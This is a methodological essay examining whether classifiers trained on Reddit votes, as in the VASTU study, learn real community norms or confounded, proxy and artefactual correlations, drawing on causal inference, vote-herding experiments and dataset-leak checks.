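# Do supervised models of community value learn genuine norms or spurious correlations?

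## The claim, the study behind it and what could explain its results

Supervised models of community value are classifiers trained on members' past votes to predict which contributions an online community will approve of. Reddit is a convenient place to build them because it is divided into topical forums, called subreddits, where members vote comments up or down. A comment's score is roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes. A platform could use a decent classifier to rank feeds by what each community tends to like, and moderators could use it to find good comments to promote as well as bad ones to delete.

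Researchers also use these classifiers to find out what a community values. After training, they compute feature attributions, which measure how much each input feature moved a model's prediction, and read the large ones as a description of the community's preferences. Goyal, Zhan and Lambert (2026) did this for 15 subreddits in *VASTU*. The patterns looked sensible to them, and in the January version of the paper they wrote that such patterns suggest that "supervised models learn genuine community norms rather than spurious correlations in data". In the limitations section of the revised version, they write that the patterns may be surface regularities.

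The two statements are compatible, because "suggest" is a weak claim, but they have different implications for anyone who wants to use the result. For example, a classifier might give comments on r/personalfinance, a subreddit where people ask for help with debt, savings and taxes, credit for supportive wording ("you're not alone in this", "good on you for asking"). If members reward support itself, a feed that ranks supportive comments higher would give them more of what they want. But the same feed would fill up with kind comments that nobody particularly valued if supportive wording is only correlated with high scores.

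### How the study worked

The data are 75,000 comments from May 2016 to February 2017. The 15 subreddits fall into five topics: gaming, science, Q&A, advice and politics. Goyal and colleagues marked a comment HIGH if its score lay above the 95th percentile and LOW if it lay below the 70th. This HIGH or LOW mark is the approval label, the target that the classifiers learn to predict. The quarter of comments between the two thresholds gets no label, so the models only ever face a choice between a top-5% comment and one from the bottom 70%, which is easier than ranking two middling comments. (Scores also depend on timing and visibility, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge.)

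The simpler models used more than 80 measured features of each comment, sorted into 11 groups for interpretation. The prosociality group combines scores for agreement, politeness and support. Other groups cover toxicity, emotional tone, readability, questions, first-person pronouns, swearing and internet slang, references to past or future, and words that signal reasoning, such as words for causation or certainty. All 11 groups describe wording and none records who posted the comment or when, so these models cannot show whether posting time matters.

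The table gives the accuracy of three kinds of model. Logistic regression adds up the features, giving each a fixed weight. XGBoost builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, so it can pick up combinations of features. ModernBERT is a neural network that reads the text of the comment. Each kind has local models, each trained on one community, and a global model, trained on all 15 pooled together.

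| Model | Global AUROC | Local AUROC (mean over communities) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| XGBoost | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| ModernBERT | 0.73 | 0.74 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model scores a random HIGH comment above a random LOW one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The best local models therefore rank about 74 of every 100 such pairs correctly, and the local XGBoost models about 67. Both results are better than guessing, but modest given how far apart the two classes are.

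In the January version, by comparison, DialogRPT, an existing model that predicts scores from Reddit-wide data, reached 0.59 with no further training. Ranking comments only by how non-toxic they are gave 0.45, slightly worse than chance. The trained models therefore picked up more than harmlessness and generic Reddit popularity.

Goyal and colleagues draw conclusions about norms from the accuracy figures as well as the attributions. Local models were more accurate than global ones, which they take as a sign that norms differ between communities. Large language models that were prompted but not trained on the labels did much worse. A reasoning model scored 0.53, and the best prompted result in the revised version is 0.62. They infer that the task "requires learning community norms rather than test-time reasoning".

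Neither inference follows from these results alone. Suppose that some quirk of the data, unrelated to anyone's taste, linked certain wording to high scores in each subreddit. A model trained on the labels would learn the quirk and a prompted model could not, so the trained model would be more accurate. If the quirk differed between subreddits, local models would also beat global ones. The local advantage is only 0.01 for the stronger models, XGBoost and ModernBERT, and the January version has no repeated training runs to show whether a gap that small is more than noise. The accuracy gaps do establish that the labelled data contain something predictive that general knowledge of Reddit does not supply, and that part of it is specific to each community.

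Goyal and colleagues also computed SHAP values for XGBoost. A SHAP value is a feature's share of the difference between one prediction and a baseline prediction, calculated using Lloyd Shapley's formula for dividing winnings among players in a game. A positive value means that the feature pushed the prediction towards HIGH. In the advice communities, prosocial language (agreeable, polite and supportive) had the largest average of any feature group, +0.121. In the gaming communities its average was −0.056, so there the same kind of language lowered predicted approval on average.

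The chart describes only XGBoost, which orders about two pairs in three correctly, so it leaves out whatever ModernBERT learned beyond that. Its results do look like a discovery about norms, since people who ask strangers for help with their debts would presumably like some kindness, and people arguing about a game might find it cloying. But a plausible explanation is weaker evidence than it feels, because one could have been found whichever direction the effects went. The January version explains that politics comments were the easiest to predict because members consistently value things like well-reasoned arguments and civility. Yet in the same paper's attributions, reasoning words and prosocial language both count slightly against a politics comment. For the reasoning words, the paper gives a new and possibly correct explanation, that analytical phrasing may come across as hedging.

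### What a norm is

Social scientists have long distinguished two meanings of "norm". In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) separate descriptive norms (what most people do) from injunctive norms (what most people approve or disapprove of). They studied littering, where the two can easily differ. A path covered in wrappers is good evidence that people litter there, but many of those people would disapprove of littering if asked. They also point out that the two kinds of norm can work against each other in the same situation.

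The difference matters in practice for a classifier of votes. Suppose 90% of comments in r/personalfinance are polite, which is a fact about what members do. If voters don't care about politeness, 90% of the HIGH comments and 90% of the LOW comments will be polite, and politeness won't help a classifier tell them apart. Comparing HIGH and LOW comments is therefore at least an attempt to measure approval. But when a standard is so strong that everybody obeys it, or moderators delete every breach, the data contain no breaches for a model to learn from, so a community's most firmly held norms may leave no trace in its classifier.

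For the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, a norm requires more than shared approval. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Norms in the Wild*, she understands norms as rules that people prefer to follow if they have certain empirical expectations about how others behave and will behave, and normative expectations about what others think people ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* stresses that the preference has its effect only when combined with the belief that others will conform. By this standard, a few thousand people who each privately enjoy kind comments do not yet have a norm of kindness, because they would also need to expect kindness of one another.

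Vote data don't record people's expectations, so no vote classifier could establish a norm in Bicchieri's sense. To keep the question answerable, we can use a looser definition, in which a community norm is a shared standard by which members approve or disapprove of an attribute of a contribution, so that having the attribute changes approval when all else is equal. An average of votes isn't enough to show that a standard is shared, because a small group of enthusiasts can move the average. But classifiers are supposed to reveal that an attribute changes approval, which is a causal claim.

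Some notation makes the gap visible. Write *S* = 1 for a comment with supportive wording and *S* = 0 for one without. A classifier learns from

P(HIGH | *S* = 1) − P(HIGH | *S* = 0),

the difference in approval between the supportive and unsupportive comments that people happened to write. A norm concerns

P(HIGH | do(*S* = 1)) − P(HIGH | do(*S* = 0)),

where "do", a notation from causal inference, means that somebody sets the wording of a comment and leaves everything else about it alone. The first quantity can be large while the second is zero, and there are several ways for that to happen.

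### Four reasons why supportive wording might go with high scores

The simplest explanation is a norm by which members reward support itself. Suppose someone in r/personalfinance asks which of three credit cards to pay off first, and one reply is "Start with the card that has the highest rate and pay the minimum on the others." If so, adding "This is very fixable, and you're asking the right question" to the start of the reply would get it more upvotes on average, even with the same author, thread and minute of posting.

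Supportive wording could also be a proxy, meaning that members do not reward it in itself but it reliably accompanies something they do reward. Perhaps most people who write reassuring sentences have also read the whole post, noticed that one of the cards has a promotional rate about to expire, and worked out a payment plan. If members are voting for the plan, a comment would lose votes without it but not without the reassurance. A model that relies on the proxy will often pick the right comments, because supportive comments do tend to be useful, and that may be good enough for plain ranking. It goes wrong when supportive wording no longer accompanies useful advice, which could happen if writers learn that the feed favours a warm tone and adopt it without working out a plan.

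A confounder is something outside the attribute that affects both the attribute and the votes. Posting time is an obvious candidate. The first people to answer a new thread might tend to encourage the poster, while latecomers mostly correct details, and early comments might win more votes simply because more readers see them. Suppose that 60% of 1,000 early comments are supportive, compared with 20% of 1,000 late ones, and that 40% of early comments and 10% of late ones end up HIGH, whatever their tone. Then 260 of the 800 supportive comments are HIGH (32.5%), against 240 of the 1,200 unsupportive ones (20%). The gap is 12.5 percentage points, even though tone has no effect on anyone's vote. A model that is given the wording but not the posting time can only fit this gap through the wording. An author's standing could also be a confounder, if well-known regulars write warmly and also get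 upvotes because they are well known.

Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) write in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* that spurious correlations in text require a factor that is informative, in the training data, about both the features and the label.

The remaining possibility is a dataset artefact, a link between attribute and label that researchers create by how they collect, filter, label or process the data. For example, very short comments such as "Good luck!" or "Hang in there" are supportive, and plausibly most of them score low. If a research team drops every comment under ten words, as teams often do to reduce noise, it removes many supportive LOW comments and keeps the supportive HIGH ones. Support then correlates with approval in the remaining comments, though it might not across the whole site.

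Correlations produced by a confounder or an artefact count as spurious here. Proxies are a separate category because a proxy stands in for something members do approve of, such as good advice. The distinction matters to whoever deploys the model, since relying on a proxy has different consequences from relying on a spurious correlation.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) notes that causal and confounded links often occur together, as with the word "not" in datasets of contradictory sentences. Negating a sentence can make it contradict another one, but the crowdworkers who wrote the examples also tended to use "not" whenever they needed a contradiction. Supportive wording in r/personalfinance could easily be similar, with a small true effect and a larger effect of posting time. It is therefore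 more useful to ask how much of the gap each explanation accounts for than to say that models learn "genuine norms rather than spurious correlations", which implies that only one applies.

### The dispute over the word "spurious"

Researchers in natural language processing have argued about what makes a correlation spurious, and the strictest answer on offer would condemn nearly everything in the VASTU attribution chart at once. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, hold that in a language understanding task no single feature should carry information about the label. With two equally common labels, each feature taken alone should leave the chances at 50:50:

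p(*y* | *x*ᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature *x*ᵢ.

They call tasks that meet this condition competency problems. Their example is the word "amazing" in film reviews, which goes with positive sentiment in any ordinary sample. A competent reader knows that the word can also be negated or used sarcastically, and would never judge a review's sentiment by that word alone, because the meaning depends on how the words combine. On this view, a model that has learned that "amazing" means positive has learned about reviewers' habits rather than about language.

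Gardner and colleagues also give a simple model of how artefacts arise, and it fits the "Good luck!" example almost exactly. Start from data in which a feature tells nothing about the label. Now let a collector reject examples that have the feature together with the negative label, with probability *r*. Among the surviving examples with the feature, the share with the positive label is

1 / (2 − *r*).

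With *r* = 0 this share is one half. If a length filter removes half of the supportive LOW comments, it is two thirds. Collecting more data by the same procedure does not help, since the share stays at 1 / (2 − *r*) however large the sample becomes. More data only makes the deviation from one half more statistically significant. A very mild filter, *r* = 0.05, moves the share from 50% to 51.3%. That deviation is about 0.8 standard errors among 1,000 supportive comments, too small to notice, but about 3.6 among 20,000, where it looks like a solid finding. In a dataset of VASTU's size, statistical significance is therefore close to worthless as a sign that a link reflects a norm.

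Models do pick such links up. Gardner and colleagues tested the words in SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs in which a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Even after a conservative correction for testing 28,000 words, they found a great many with a detectable tie to one label, among them words as bland as "for", "to" and "near". They then fed single words to a model that had trained on SNLI. The 50 words with the strongest tie to "follows" raised the model's probability for that answer by 14.7 percentage points on average over the 50 with the weakest. (Single-word inputs are very unnatural, as they say themselves, so the effect inside real sentences could differ.)

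Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this definition conflates two properties that can occur separately. The first is whether a feature is informative about the label, which can be computed from the data. The second, which he calls counterfactual invariance, is whether the label would stay the same if someone changed the feature. Determining this requires a causal model of how the data were generated. He shows the difference with a toy grammar that generates sentences such as "the pizza turned out to be crispy and delicious". Each sentence has a food, a linking verb that may be negated, and an adjective, and only the verb and the adjective determine the sentiment.

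Suppose the reviewers in this toy world mostly praise pizza and mostly complain about sushi. The grammar produces positive pizza sentences and negative sushi sentences with probability (1 + α)/4 each, and negative pizza sentences and positive sushi sentences with probability (1 − α)/4 each. The chance that a pizza sentence is positive is then (1 + α)/2. At α = 0.6, 80% of pizza sentences and 20% of sushi sentences are positive, so the food strongly predicts sentiment. Yet replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a sentence never changes its sentiment. Nearly everyone would call this correlation spurious, and both definitions classify it as spurious.

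They differ on the adjective. "Delicious" also goes with positive sentiment, and Gardner and colleagues would put it in the same class as "pizza", but replacing it with "disappointing" flips the sentiment. Eisenstein shows that the adjective becomes uninformative only if negated and plain verbs are balanced in exactly the right way between positive and negative sentences, and there is no reason to expect that balance in unbiased data. He also shows that when negation is equally common in positive and negative sentences and appears half the time, neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the sentiment by itself, although changing either one flips it. So a feature can be informative without having any effect, or the other way round.

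The reverse case would occur in r/personalfinance if members liked reassurance that comes with a plan and disliked reassurance that comes alone. Suppose that among comments with a plan, supportive ones are HIGH 70% of the time and neutral ones 50%, while among comments without a plan, supportive ones are HIGH 10% of the time and neutral ones 30%. If half of the comments of each tone contain a plan, supportive and neutral comments are both HIGH 40% of the time overall. The correlation between reassurance and approval is then exactly zero, so an average over all comments would suggest that members don't care about reassurance, even though they have a definite view about it.

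Joshi and colleagues describe a feature by two probabilities, which helps with cases like this. The probability of necessity is the chance that removing the feature from an example that has both the feature and the label would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example without it would produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores near zero on both. A negation scores high on necessity but low on sufficiency, because the effect of "not" depends on the words around it. For votes on comments, both probabilities are probably low for almost any attribute, even one that reflects a norm, because votes depend on so much else. But both are zero if a confounder, an artefact or a proxy fully explains the link between the attribute and the votes.

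### Why the dispute matters for taste

Gardner and colleagues concede that relying on the word "amazing" is useful if the aim is to classify film reviews accurately, but they consider it misleading if the aim is to test whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment. VASTU can serve both as a benchmark for feed ranking, where any cue that keeps working is acceptable, and as evidence about what communities value, where the cue has to be the right one. Good accuracy at feed ranking therefore doesn't establish that a model has learned what communities value.

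Their strict definition doesn't carry over to community preferences, though. It rests on the idea that meaning comes from combinations of words, so no single word should predict anything on its own. Preferences need not work that way. Some subreddit may simply like kindness in nearly any comment, whatever the subject. A single feature *should* then predict approval, and a model that uses it has learned the norm correctly. Calling the link spurious because it is simple would rule out the simplest norms by definition.

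The standard repair for a spurious correlation, rebalancing the training data until the feature and the label are no longer linked, would do damage here. Joshi and colleagues find that rebalancing makes sense for features like the director's name. For features that matter to the label, it does not make the model indifferent to them, and removing such a feature from the model's internal representation hurts its accuracy considerably. Rebalancing the r/personalfinance data so that supportive comments were HIGH and LOW equally often would remove both the effect of posting time and any norm of supportiveness from the data.

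Eisenstein's causal definition fits the case much better. He notes that in many language tasks it is unclear whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text, since a reviewer may know the verdict before writing. This complication doesn't arise with votes, because the comment comes first. But his definition requires domain knowledge, and he argues that no meaningful notion of spuriousness is possible without it. For film reviews there is plenty of such knowledge, as everyone who speaks English knows that "delicious" is praise and "pizza" is a food. Feder and colleagues describe a common test that relies on the same kind of knowledge, in which the analyst changes something they believe to be irrelevant and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same.

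There is no independent reference for what a subreddit values. The researchers set out to learn whether supportive wording matters to the members of r/personalfinance, so they can't assume the answer when sorting genuine correlations from spurious ones. Calling an attribution pattern genuine because it is interpretable comes close to doing that. A pattern is interpretable when it matches what the researcher already expected of an advice forum, so the judgment that it is genuine rests mostly on that expectation.

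Stability across settings is also a poorer guide to community value than to sentiment. Eisenstein argues that non-causal links can be expected to break in new settings, because how often people write about pizza varies between places much more readily than the meaning of "delicious" does. A sentiment cue that fails on new data is therefore suspect. But VASTU starts from the premise that norms differ between communities, and they may well change over time too. A cue that works in one subreddit but fails in another may be spurious or may reflect a real local norm. A cue that works in both could reflect a shared norm or the advantage of posting early, which plausibly exists all over Reddit.

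The explanations imply different results on a set of checks, which can therefore help distinguish between them. The table shows the results expected for a model that does use supportive wording, assuming each time that only one explanation applies. A held-out community is one whose data was not used in training.

| Check | Norm | Proxy | Confounder (posting time) | Dataset artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
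| Attribution for supportive wording | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Link in a held-out community | Holds if members there share the norm | Holds if kindness and good advice go together there | Holds if early comments are kinder and score higher there | Holds if the same filters shaped the data |
| Link in new data from the same community, without the old filters | Stays | Stays while the pairing lasts | Stays | Shrinks or vanishes |
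| Link among comments with the same posting time | Stays | Stays, unless the quality of advice is also equal | Vanishes | Probably stays |
| Change only the wording, rerun the model | Prediction moves | Prediction moves | Prediction moves | Prediction moves |
| Change only the wording, ask members | Approval moves | No change | No change | No change |

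## Check whether votes record community approval

Apart from the last row, where members judge the comments themselves, every check in that table relies on votes as a measure of approval. But a comment's score depends on how many people saw it as well as on what they thought of it. Roughly,

score ≈ *n* × (*u* − *d*),

where *n* is the number of potential voters who see the comment, *u* is the share of them who upvote it and *d* is the share who downvote it. A norm would affect *u* − *d*, while *n* is just visibility.

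If two thousand people see a reply at the top of a busy r/personalfinance thread, and 3% upvote it and 1% downvote it, it ends up with about 40 points. If another reply arrives late and only a hundred people see it, and 15% upvote it and 1% downvote it, it gets 14 points. The late reply earned seven times as many points per reader, but the early one is much more likely to be marked HIGH.

A model could in principle predict every score perfectly without learning anything about approval. If readers upvoted all comments at the same rate, scores would be proportional to *n*, the number of readers who saw each comment. A model that sees only text would have to infer *n* from the wording, but the wording often reveals it. For example, a reply that starts "To add to what others have said" probably wasn't the first one posted.

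The LOW label is arguably a worse measure of approval. A comment can stay near zero because readers disliked it, because they were indifferent, or because nobody scrolled down that far. VASTU takes its thresholds from *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (Goyal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of upvoted comments, which used the 70th percentile because scores barely rise up to that point. LOW therefore consists largely of comments that collected few votes, and a classifier may partly be separating comments that people noticed from those they didn't.

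Visibility also depends on earlier votes. Tausczik and Cupani describe how platforms use net votes to order comments and hide some of them, so a comment that does well early gets more readers.

### What one random vote does

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) measured herding, where people follow the votes they can already see, on a social news site. They randomly upvoted some of 101,281 new comments (UPI, 2013), downvoted others and left the rest alone. Because the votes were assigned at random, differences in comment quality can't explain the results. An upvote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final scores by 25% on average.

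Random downvotes had no clear effect on final scores. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) reports that some readers added their own downvotes while others upvoted to correct the random ones, and the two reactions cancelled out.

The experimenters also asked whether the fake votes attracted a different kind of voter or changed how the same people voted, and found little evidence that they attracted different voters. More people voted on the treated comments, but the proportion of upvotes also changed within groups of users. So early votes can change *u* as well as *n*, and even a researcher who knew exactly how many people saw each comment couldn't recover what they would have thought of it on their own.

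The Reddit evidence is closer to VASTU but less clear-cut. *Your (social) media votes matter* (Sieff, 2017) describes an experiment in which Tim Weninger monitored 93,019 new posts and randomly gave each an upvote, a downvote or no vote. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015) reports that a random upvote raised a post's final score by 11.02% on average and its chance of reaching 2,000 points by 24.6%. A random downvote lowered the final score by 5.15%. According to Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*, the researchers expected early votes to matter more than late ones, but the delay before voting generally made no significant difference.

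VASTU contains comments rather than posts, though, and comments responded differently to random votes. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) reports no positive herding after a random upvote on a comment, while a random downvote cut the final score by 37.4% on average. Muchnik and his co-authors found nearly the reverse on the other site. The Reddit result deserves more weight here because VASTU's comments come from the same site, although the experiments date from 2014 and the comments from 2016 and 2017. Since the two results disagree, a correction formula should not rely on a single herding effect.

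If early downvotes strongly affect a comment's final score on Reddit, a few people could shape what looks like a community's taste. For example, a blunt reply might annoy one early reader, who downvotes it, and later readers might then ignore it or downvote it too. A classifier trained on many such threads would learn to predict lower scores for blunt replies, even if most members don't mind bluntness.

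However, herding by itself doesn't create a link between wording and votes. The experimenters assigned their votes at random, which only makes the labels noisier and lowers a classifier's accuracy. Herding produces a spurious correlation only if some kinds of wording tend to get an early advantage, as they would if supportive people also tended to reply early. Herding then makes that advantage larger. It also amplifies the effect of real preferences, so the size of an attribution is a poor guide to the strength of a norm even when the norm exists.

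### How much of a score is luck

The best-known estimate comes from *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006), which offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants. Some participants chose songs without knowing what anyone else had chosen. The others were divided among eight "worlds", each starting with zero downloads, and could see how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. The same song's success varied between worlds, and it varied more when the researchers listed songs in order of popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

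Gilbert (2013) found something similar on Reddit itself by following links that people submitted more than once. In *Widespread Underprovision on Reddit*, he estimates that users overlooked 52% of the most popular links the first time someone posted them. The content of the link was the same each time, so the first score was a bad measure of how much Reddit users would like it. (A new title or a different subreddit might account for some of the later success.)

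Votes are still informative. *Discussion quality diffuses in the digital public square* (2017) randomized whether comments on large public Facebook Pages were ordered by recency or by social feedback. People who got the feedback ordering saw better comments and wrote better ones in response, which wouldn't have happened if popularity were only luck.

### What members and moderators say they value

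Researchers can also ask people what they value in their communities. In *What Makes Online Communities ‘Better’?*, Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2022) surveyed 2,769 Reddit users about 2,151 subreddits, using nine values condensed from their earlier taxonomy of 29. On average, quality of content was the most important value, and community size and democracy were the least important. Communities differed most on safety, meaning the absence of offensive or harassing behaviour, which was the most important value in 171 communities and the least important in 176.

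This supports VASTU's premise that communities differ, but it can't confirm the positive attribution for prosocial language in advice communities, because supportive wording isn't one of the nine values. Someone who ranks quality first may consider reassurance either part of a good answer or unnecessary. The survey also found disagreement within communities, and between moderators and other members. Moderators' desire for more democracy, for instance, was 56.7% lower than other members'. The answer to what a community values may therefore depend on whom one asks.

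Prosocial behaviour was the attribute moderators most commonly wanted to encourage in a 2024 survey by Lambert, Choi and Chandrasekharan, according to Goyal, Lambert and colleagues. Goyal's team then tried to find out what communities reward in practice, and got two rather different answers from the same site.

For the first, they collected 16,000 highly upvoted comments from 80 subreddits, half from 2016 and half from 2022. They showed each comment to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and asked for up to three traits that might explain its success. After grouping similar keywords, they had 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022. Humour and relatability appeared in almost every subreddit, and prosociality appeared in 56 of the 80 in 2016 and 49 in 2022.

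Two annotators checked a sample and found that the comments showed 77% of the traits GPT-4o had listed. This is a reasonable check on whether a comment is funny, but it doesn't test whether the humour earned votes. The prompt told GPT-4o that the comment had received many upvotes and included no LOW comment for comparison. Like politeness in the earlier example, humour could be common in the top comments only because it is common throughout the subreddit.

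For the second answer, they did compare HIGH and LOW comments, up to 2,500 of each per subreddit. They combined automatic scores for supportiveness, agreement and politeness into one prosociality score and tested whether it predicted the label. In most subreddits with a statistically significant result, more prosocial comments were less likely to be HIGH. The share was 76.3% in 2016 (45 of 59 subreddits) and 82% in 2022 (41 of 50), with the subreddit numbers calculated from the counts they give.

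So one method found that most of these communities value prosociality, while the other found that it was a disadvantage in most of them. Measurement probably explains part of the conflict, since only 46.1% of the comments that GPT-4o had labelled prosocial received a high automatic score for prosociality. Visibility could explain another part, because a clearly prosocial comment like "Thanks, that's really helpful!" usually sits deep in a thread, where few people will vote on it. Or voters may care less about kindness than moderators do. We can't tell from the votes alone which explanation is right.

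A match between a community's written rules and the values extracted from its top comments is weaker evidence than it seems that votes record approval. r/legaladvice and r/science both discourage personal anecdotes, and GPT-4o did not extract "personal" as a value from either. But moderators remove comments that break the rules, and the study's data exclude removed comments, so anecdotes could have been missing from the top comments even if voters approved of them.

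### Members who keep silent

Votes and comments also leave out people who don't take part, which matters because a norm has to be shared. In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026) asked members of political subreddits whether they would post an opinion that they held and considered acceptable to post there. They analyzed 439 responses from 58 people in twelve subreddits. People who thought they were in the minority were likely to share their view 27.9% of the time, compared with 52.8% for people who thought the majority agreed with them (the paper gives this second figure as 47.2% in one place).

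Upvoting is anonymous, so it should be safer, and the gap was smaller. Participants were likely to upvote 65.4% of the views they thought unpopular and 83.0% of those they thought popular. The difference fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.07) in a statistical model that controlled for factors such as posting frequency and strength of agreement. The researchers also hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so the result is only suggestive.

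To see how silence could affect a label, suppose that 70% of a subreddit's members hold one view and 30% hold the other, everybody knows which view is more common, and people act as they told the survey they would. Only about 18% of the comments would express the minority view. If 100 members read one comment of each kind, 58 would upvote the majority comment and 20 the minority one. That is a ratio of nearly three to one, compared with about 2.3 to one among the members themselves. The votes would rank the two views correctly but exaggerate the consensus, and herding could exaggerate it further.

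Silence may also make subreddits look more different than they are. Zhao and her co-authors found that people with minority views were less willing to post where moderators removed more content. This is only an association, and the subreddits were political, so it may not apply to people discussing credit cards. I expect less fear of disagreement in r/personalfinance, but someone who finds the reassurance there cloying might still not say so.

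### What VASTU's threshold test can show

In VASTU, Goyal and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the threshold for labeling a comment HIGH. They changed it from the top 5% of comments to the top 10% and the top 1%, and measured the accuracy of four models again. All four were more accurate at stricter thresholds, and their ranking stayed the same. As the threshold tightened from 10% to 5% to 1%, the local logistic regression's accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.69 to 0.74, and ModernBERT's rose from 0.70 to 0.74 to 0.79.

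This answers their question of whether trained models beat prompted ones only because of the chosen cutoff. They also take it to show that the most upvoted comments are more distinctive in their language. That would not by itself show that the norms are clearest at the top, because both approval and visibility could produce this pattern. If members reward supportive wording, the top 1% should contain more of it than the top 10%, and the comments should be easier to classify. But a comment can hardly reach the top 1% without a large audience, so any wording that goes with early replies or busy threads should also be most common there. The random upvotes on Reddit posts had a larger proportional effect on the chance of reaching 2,000 points than on the average score, which again suggests that luck matters a lot at the top.

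The test can distinguish very little, as a short calculation shows. Assume that the classifier's output and the comment's score, suitably rescaled, both follow a bell curve, with correlation ρ. The average gap in output between HIGH and LOW comments is then ρ times the average gap in score. If LOW is everything below the 70th percentile, the gap in score is 2.25 standard deviations when HIGH is the top 10%, 2.56 for the top 5% and 3.16 for the top 1%. Setting ρ to about 0.27 reproduces the middle AUROC, and the other two then follow.

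| HIGH threshold | Observed AUROC, logistic regression | AUROC implied by ρ = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Top 5% | 0.69 | 0.69 (fitted) |
| Top 1% | 0.74 | 0.73 |

One weak correlation, the same at every threshold, accounts for nearly all of the rise. The calculation doesn't depend on what causes the correlation, so the cause could be a norm, a proxy, posting time or a mixture of these.

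GPT-4o also improved, from 0.57 to 0.60 to 0.64, without training on these labels. This is slight evidence that the top comments are recognisable from general knowledge and not just from quirks of the dataset. But GPT-4o was presumably trained on plenty of Reddit and learned what early and visible comments tend to look like, so its improvement doesn't rule out visibility as an explanation either.

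The paper also defines LOW inconsistently. The main text puts it below the 70th percentile, which covers 70% of comments, but the appendix on thresholds calls it the bottom 30%. I think "bottom 30%" is a mistake, because the same sentence gives the cutoff as 0.70 and the earlier study also used the 70th percentile. If LOW did mean the bottom 30%, the AUROC for the top 5% in the calculation above would rise from 0.69 to 0.73 with the same correlation, nearly as large an increase as the strictest HIGH threshold produces. Anyone reusing the benchmark should check which definition the code uses.

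### How to check the label

The most informative check is to have members judge comments without seeing the votes. For r/personalfinance, it could go like this:

1. Draw 400 random pairs, each with one HIGH and one LOW comment. Show members the original post and the comment being answered, but hide scores, usernames, timestamps and the original order.
2. Ask several members which comment in each pair they would rather upvote. Recruit people who mostly read as well as people who post, since the votes underrepresent the former.
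3. Count how often the majority prefers the HIGH comment. This is on the same scale as AUROC, so 50% would mean that the label has nothing to do with these members' approval. With 400 pairs, the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points.
4. Run the classifier on the pairs where members clearly preferred the LOW comment. If it still tends to pick the HIGH one, it has learned something about votes that these members don't endorse, quite possibly visibility.

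Researchers should then adjust the vote data for time and position, ideally by comparing comments posted in the same thread within a few minutes of each other. If the link between supportive wording and HIGH disappears, timing probably explained it. They should match comments on position at arrival, such as the number of earlier replies, rather than on final position. Likes move a comment up the page, so matching on final position would hide some of the approval the researchers want to measure.

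Comparing scores with other signals, such as awards or thanks from the person who asked, also helps. Comments need readers to earn any of these, so agreement between them means little unless the comments had similar exposure. Disagreement is more useful. For example, if supportive replies get more upvotes than equally visible neutral ones but no more thanks from the people who asked, the tone may appeal mainly to onlookers.

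Blind judgements remove herding and most of the effect of visibility, but they can't separate the effect of supportive wording from that of the good advice that may come with it. Members would have to judge edited versions of the same comment to separate the two.

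## Look for leaks and shortcuts in the dataset

Even if members of r/personalfinance prefer the HIGH comments in a blind test, a classifier may predict those labels for reasons unrelated to their preferences. The dataset may contain a leak, which is information in the input that reveals the label but would be unavailable or irrelevant when somebody judges a new comment. For example, Reddit users in 2016 could give a comment an award called gold, and its author might then edit in a line such as "thanks for the gold!" A model can learn that this line goes with high scores, but the line doesn't help judge a comment that someone has just posted.

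A partial-input baseline is a simple way to look for shortcuts. Researchers hide the part of the input that should decide the label and check whether a classifier can still predict the label. In 2018, Gururangan et al. and Poliak et al. did this with SNLI and similar datasets of sentence pairs, training classifiers on only the second sentence of each pair. Because the labels describe how the two sentences relate, these classifiers should have done no better than chance, but on SNLI they did much better.

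With comments, the same result is harder to interpret. A classifier given only the length of each comment might beat chance because of a leak, or because members like thorough answers. So good accuracy from a partial input is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove there is a problem. The most informative partial inputs are those that members wouldn't be judging at all, such as posting time or position in the thread.

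### Collection dates

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, assembled 2.8 million texts with labels from voters, editors, moderators and prize juries, and documented many of the leaks they found. One task is to distinguish posts that moderators removed from posts that they kept, in nine subreddits. The removed posts came from an existing research corpus spanning eleven months. The team collected the kept posts itself, and its first attempt covered only one to six days in each subreddit. A post about the news of those days was therefore very likely to be a kept one.

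The team used a character n-gram probe to find the problem. The probe is a logistic regression that predicts the label from the short runs of characters (n-grams) in a text. For example, the three-letter runs in "bonus" are "bon", "onu" and "nus". The probe can't represent a text's argument or humor, so it relies on surface features. Its most predictive features included words tied to the collection dates, such as the names of news events.

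The team repaired the data by sampling kept posts evenly across the eleven months and stripping bot and moderator notices from both classes. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.806 to 0.760 for the five humour subreddits and from 0.834 to 0.808 for the four about books and stories. The AUROC of the full model, a fine-tuned language model that reads the whole text, fell by 0.02 to 0.03, to about 0.81 and 0.88 for the two groups. Spangher and colleagues attribute this drop to the dates, although stripping the notices may account for some of it.

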